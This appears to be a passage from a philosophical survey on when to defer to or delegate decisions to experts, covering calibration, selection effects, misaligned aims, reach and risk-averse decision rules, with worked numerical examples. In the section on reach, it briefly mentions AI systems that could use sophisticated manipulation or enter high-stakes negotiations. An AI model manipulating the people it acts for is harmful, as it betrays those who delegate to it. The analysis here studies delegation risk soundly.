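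In ordinary life, a person's mistakes can be predictable without a predictor, because someone can choose the questions. Suppose a geographer and the agent each answer the same 100 questions, all with two possible answers. The geographer gives credence 0.8 to each of his answers and gets 80 right. The agent gives credence 0.6 to each of hers and gets 60 right, and her mistakes are independent of his. A quizmaster keeps the 20 questions he got wrong and only 10 of those he got right. Of these 30 questions, he has 10 right and she has 18.

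| | Average gain from even bets on all 100 | Brier score on all 100 | Average gain from even bets on the selected 30 | Brier score on the selected 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographer | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Agent | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

On a question drawn at random from the 100, she should prefer the geographer's answer, and she expects it to be more accurate. If she knows that the question comes from the selected 30, both the preference and the expectation reverse. The geographer is no less capable or rational in this case. If he knew how the quizmaster selected the questions, he would reverse his answers and win two bets out of three.

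Dorst uses the same idea to question a common argument that people are irrationally overconfident. Psychologists often find that people's answers are right less often than their confidence suggests. For example, only 60% of the answers they are 80% confident in might be correct. Dorst argues that this gap is evidence of irrationality only if you should defer to the credences that would be rational for those people. If you did defer, learning that the average rational credence in their answers is 80% would make you 80% confident of each answer, and learning whether some answers were right wouldn't change your confidence in the others.

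The argument fails if you know something relevant that they didn't. Someone whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook can be wrong about most cities without being irrational. Dorst's main point is that the test results are also information of this kind. If you learn that someone got an unusually large share of the whole test wrong, you should expect fewer of the answers they were 80% confident in to be right, even if 80% was the rational credence.

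In one of his calculations, someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and 70% of them are right. If you were deferring to the rational credences, your credence that this person is substantially overconfident should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if you already had information that made you expect the share of correct answers to be ten percentage points lower at every level of rational credence, your credence that they are overconfident should instead fall to 22%.

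Dorst also ran a study with 200 US residents. Each saw 20 pairs of cities, drawn at random from the 190 possible pairs of the 20 most populous US cities. For each pair, they said which city had more people and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. He excluded one person who failed an attention check. Afterwards, he called a pair easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right, and hard if fewer were.

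| | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Average gain from an even bet on a participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 75.1% | 45.2% | −0.10 |
| Easy pairs | 84.7% | 92.1% | 0.84 |
| All pairs | 79.8% | 68.0% | 0.36 |

The last column is a new calculation from his figures. Sorting the pairs by how many people got them right has a similar effect to writing hard questions to mislead people, though nobody did that here. Even perfectly rational people would be right less often than they expected on the pairs that turned out hard, and more often on those that turned out easy.

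To find out how large this effect should be, Dorst simulated someone who knows the exact bias of every coin and predicts how each will land. In trials where 60% of the predictions came true, the simulated person's average confidence was 72.7%. Where 90% came true, it was only 77%. The participants did worse than a similar simulation adjusted to match their results, so Dorst concludes that, if the simulation is a good model of the test, they weren't perfectly rational. But they were closer to it than a simple comparison of confidence with correct answers would suggest. He presents the study as a proof of concept, not a full assessment.

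Whether an agent should rely on a participant depends on how the question was chosen. If the pair of cities is random, letting the participant place an even bet has an expected value of 0.36, so an agent who knows nothing about American cities should delegate. If she learns that the pair is one of the hard ones, she would do slightly better by tossing a coin.

This doesn't mean she should prefer her *own* answer. If she knows much the same things about cities as the participants do, the hard pairs will probably mislead her too. In the quiz, she did better than the geographer because her mistakes were unrelated to his. If she had given the same answers, she would have lost the same bets, and knowing how the quizmaster chose the questions would have helped her only if she had used it to reverse her answers.

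## The well-informed expert who wants something else

So far, letting the expert decide has meant combining the expert's credences with the agent's own payoffs. But a real expert chooses by his own payoffs, and if those differ from the agent's, he can be right about everything and still choose badly for her.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in each of two states, a and b, and must bet 1 on one of them at even odds. One adviser knows which state is actual and gains whatever the agent gains. A second adviser also knows, but gains whatever the agent loses. Both advisers have a Brier score of 0, against the agent's 0.25, and both estimate every quantity exactly right, so the agent expects both to do better than she does on every measure of accuracy. But she wins 1 if the first adviser places the bet and loses 1 if the second does.

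We can also give the second adviser's aims to the expert who has credence 0.2 in the true state and always takes the losing bet.

| Adviser's credence in the true state | Brier score | Result if he shares her aims | Result if he gains what she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | −1 | 1 |

The misinformed enemy picks the bet he expects her to lose, but she wins it. So for this bet, someone's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to do well by letting them choose.

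Even bets alone wouldn't let her tell a well-informed enemy from a misinformed friend. She could find out by letting each choose whether she receives a gift of 1. A friend accepts it for her whatever his credences, because it leaves her with more in both states, and an enemy refuses it.

The two tests are still provably equivalent when aims are shared. If she could read the well-informed enemy's credences and apply her own payoffs to them, she would do perfectly. But he has no reason to tell her his credences, and if she gave him power of attorney, he would make the choices instead of her.

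### Handing over every decision

Herrmann and colleagues extend the pragmatic test to experts whose aims may differ from the agent's. They have AI systems in mind, and think researchers have worked harder on giving these systems the right aims than on deciding when the aims are close enough to justify delegating. In their model, the agent can be unsure of both the expert's credences and aims, which together make up the expert's profile.

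They prove that she would let the expert make every decision if and only if, for every profile she thinks possible, an expert with that profile would share any preference between two options that she would have after learning the profile.

To see why, suppose she would prefer the first of two options if she learned that the expert had a certain profile, but an expert with that profile would pick the second. As with the ticket sale that showed why deference requires New Reflection, we can offer her a choice between the two that is void unless the expert has this profile. She would then rather choose for herself. Conversely, if the condition holds, the expert never picks an option that she would think worse than another if she learned the expert's profile, so she can't expect to lose by delegating.

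The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The expert is certain of its own credences and aims.
- For any two options and any proposition, there is a third option that gives the result of the first if the proposition is true and of the second if it is false. This is what lets us construct the void sale.
- If the expert is indifferent between two options, the agent thinks it might pick either.
- There are two outcomes, one better for the agent than the other, and for each there is an option that guarantees it.

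The first assumption excludes modest experts, so the theorem doesn't cover people like Sybil and Phan. The proof uses the fourth assumption only for the further result that if the expert is more confident of one proposition than another, the agent must be at least as confident of the first as of the second once she learns the profile.

Herrmann and colleagues also assume that everyone maximises expected value. They accept that this is rarely true, particularly of AI systems built on neural networks, but argue that if it is hard to justify delegating everything even to experts who maximise expected value, it will be harder with opaque ones.

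The condition has been described as near-perfect alignment, but it doesn't require the expert to care about the agent. An adviser who receives a tenth of her gains and bears a tenth of her losses ranks gambles as she would with his information. Still, a small difference in ranking is enough to break the condition. Suppose an adviser knows the true state and shares her aims, except that he earns a commission of 0.1 on anything he buys for her. If someone offers her a worthless ticket for 0.05, he will buy it, because his commission outweighs her loss.

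### Handing over some decisions

The same commission does no harm if he decides only whether to buy tickets that pay 1 if a is true, at prices between 0 and 1. If a is true, he buys them all, as she would want. If b is true, he buys only tickets that cost less than 0.1, and an agent with credence 0.5 would have bought those anyway. At a price of 0.3, delegating is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to her and deciding alone is worth 0.2. At 0.05, both are worth 0.45.

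A restricted class like this leaves out the void sales and worthless tickets that would expose the disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues' underconfident forecasting system showed that a difference in credences can be harmless within such a class. The commission example shows that the same is true of a difference in aims.

The expert doesn't have to do well at every decision in the class. If someone deciding whether to defer doesn't know which decisions will come up, she can weight each by how likely it is. Suppose she expects nine tickets on a at 0.3 and one worthless ticket at 0.05. Leaving all ten to the adviser with the commission is worth 9 × 0.35 − 0.05 = 3.1, compared with 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for deciding alone.

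### An expert whose information isn't worth the price

Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which the agent should keep the decision. She can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it has an expected value of 2 for her, so she would open it.

An expert can first look inside another box, which shows him one of the two amounts that are *not* in hers. His payoff from opening her box is either her payoff plus 4 or her payoff minus 3, which she thinks are equally likely. He opens her box if he expects a positive payoff.

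| Amount he rules out | Her average payoff if he opens | Choice if he shared her aims | Choice if he gets 4 extra | Choice if he gets 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | Open | Open |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | Open | Leave shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leave shut | Open | Leave shut |
| Value of delegating | | 7/3 | 2 | 11/6 |

Each of the first three rows has a probability of 1/3. Delegating is worth the average of 2 and 11/6, which is 23/12, or about 1.92. This is slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding alone. His information would have been worth 1/3 to her if he had shared her aims, but the difference in aims costs her 5/12. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict by a wider margin, because their printed total leaves out two of the wins in their own table.)

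He easily passes the epistemic test. Her estimate of the box's contents has an expected squared error of about 28.7, compared with 21.5 for his. She would adopt his credences if she heard them, so she expects him to do better on the other strictly proper scores as well.

Their different aims matter here only because they change some of his choices. If he received a fixed extra amount between −1.5 and 1 for opening the box, he would choose as if he shared her aims, and she should delegate.

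### Reach

An expert may also be able to take on decisions that the agent can't. Herrmann and colleagues use the term "reach" for the range of problems open to a person. In their example, two people have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box unless its average content is negative.

| Equally likely contents | Average | Decision | Who can reach the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
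| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Expert only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Expert only |

Each of them is equally likely to face any of the boxes within reach. The agent expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, from her own decisions and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 from the expert's. She should therefore delegate, and would pay a fixed fee of up to about 1.23 to do so. Neither test detects this advantage, because the agent's and the expert's estimates are equally accurate and they would make the same choice if they faced the same box.

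Delegating to an enemy can be worthwhile if he has better options than the person delegating. If every option open to him is worth at least 5 to her and none of her own is worth more than 3, she should let him choose, even though he will choose the one that is worst for her. An expert's access to different options can also be a reason not to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues mention AI systems that could use sophisticated manipulation or enter high-stakes automated negotiations. Someone who would trust such a system with any decision she faces herself might still do worse by delegating if the system's decisions were more dangerous.

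To compare people with different reach, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score that subtracts gains from losses. It ranks the two people above correctly, but it counts a missed win as a loss. An expert who declines a gamble that would have won therefore scores worse than if nobody had offered it, even though the agent gets 0 in both cases. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem.

### A cautious expert

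Two people can want the same things and still disagree about how much risk to take. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a decision rule that allows more caution than expected value does. We start with an option's worst payoff and add each step up to the next better payoff, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of the probability, so that a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25. Kinney and Bright illustrate the rule in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* with a bet on a fair coin that pays 2 for tails and nothing for heads. The bet has an expected value of 1, but with squared probabilities it is worth only 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the cautious person prefers 1 for certain.

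Suppose the organiser of the village fair maximises expected value, while her well-calibrated forecaster follows this rule. His credence in rain is either 0.8 or 0.2. A ticket costs 0.1 and pays 1 if it rains. She would buy it, for an expected gain of 0.4. At a credence of 0.2, he gives the prize a weight of only 0.04, so he declines. He buys only at 0.8, so her expected gain from delegating is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. She would therefore rather decide for herself, although she expects him to be more accurate and he wants her to have as much money as possible.

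### Refusing a better-informed choice

A cautious agent can refuse to delegate even to someone just as cautious. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can be irrational to look for more evidence before deciding when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. In an example from Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the agent holds one of 100 equally likely lottery tickets, doesn't know its number, and must choose between two prize schemes.

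| Scheme | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risky | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The safe scheme is worth 1,000. With squared probabilities, the risky scheme is worth 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers the safe one.

Suppose an expert who shares her aims and her caution knows whether her number is between 1 and 11. If it is, the risky scheme is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the expert picks it. If it isn't, the schemes pay the same. Delegating therefore gives her the same results as the risky scheme, which she values at 990.1. She would rather choose the safe scheme without the information, and would pay up to 9.9 to avoid delegating. Someone who maximises expected value would delegate, because the risky scheme has an expected value of 1,090.

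The example violates a principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, that you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it both on learning that some claim is true and on learning that it is false. The cautious agent would like the risky scheme at least as much as the safe one after either answer, but she prefers the safe one beforehand. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, uses Savage's principle to explain Good's theorem about free information, that people who maximise expected value will be glad of whatever they learn.

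Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that she can't bind herself to a plan. If she could commit to taking the safe scheme whatever she heard, hearing the information would do her no harm.

### Whether caution applies to accuracy too

One might accept all this and still think the better-informed choice is better from the standpoint of truth. Buchak thinks practical and epistemic goals can conflict. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that if her kind of caution is rational, someone who cares only about accuracy can also have reason to avoid evidence.

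They apply the weights to accuracy as well as to payoffs, for two reasons. First, on Buchak's theory, caution is a way of pursuing goals, whatever they are. Second, if someone cares only about accuracy, it would be odd for practical and epistemic advice to conflict.

This requires a new score. Suppose a cautious agent has credence 0.65 in a proposition and uses the Brier score, on which lower is better. With squared probabilities, her own credence has a weighted score of 0.296, while a credence of 0.5 is sure to score 0.25, so she would expect 0.5 to be more accurate than her own credence. To avoid this, Campbell-Moore and Salow use scores on which each person still rates their own credence best, given their attitude to risk. For squared probabilities, one such score is the squared error divided by the larger of the credence and 1 minus the credence.

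On this score, suppose she can make an observation that will move her credence from 0.65 to 0.7 or 0.6, with equal probability.

| Case | Probability | Score if she looks | Score if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence would rise, proposition false | 0.15 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Credence would fall, proposition false | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Credence would fall, proposition true | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.188 |
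| Credence would rise, proposition true | 0.35 | 0.129 | 0.188 |

We start from the worst (highest) score in each column and subtract the weighted improvements. This gives 0.470 for looking and 0.455 for not looking, so she should not look. Looking makes the worst case worse, and the rule gives that case extra weight. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that for any smooth rule that gives improvements less weight than their probability, there is an example where every suitable score favours not looking.

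A critic could insist on ordinary averages and the Brier score, under which looking does better, 0.225 to 0.2275. With ordinary averages and the new score, the two options tie at 0.35. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically rational or to reject the cautious rule. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail.

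Even if caution does apply to accuracy, the two tests can still disagree about a particular piece of information. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the epistemic case for avoiding evidence arises when the evidence is weak, whereas the practical case needs evidence strong enough to change a decision. We can check this by applying their score to the lottery:

| Proposition | Weighted score without the information | Weighted score with it |
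|---|---|---|
| She holds ticket 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| She holds one of tickets 2–11 | 0.18 | 0.0198 |
| She holds one of tickets 12–100 | 0.1958 | 0 |

By this score, the information makes her opinion on the first proposition no less accurate and improves her opinions on the other two. She should be glad to have the expert's opinions about her ticket but should still refuse to let the expert choose the scheme.
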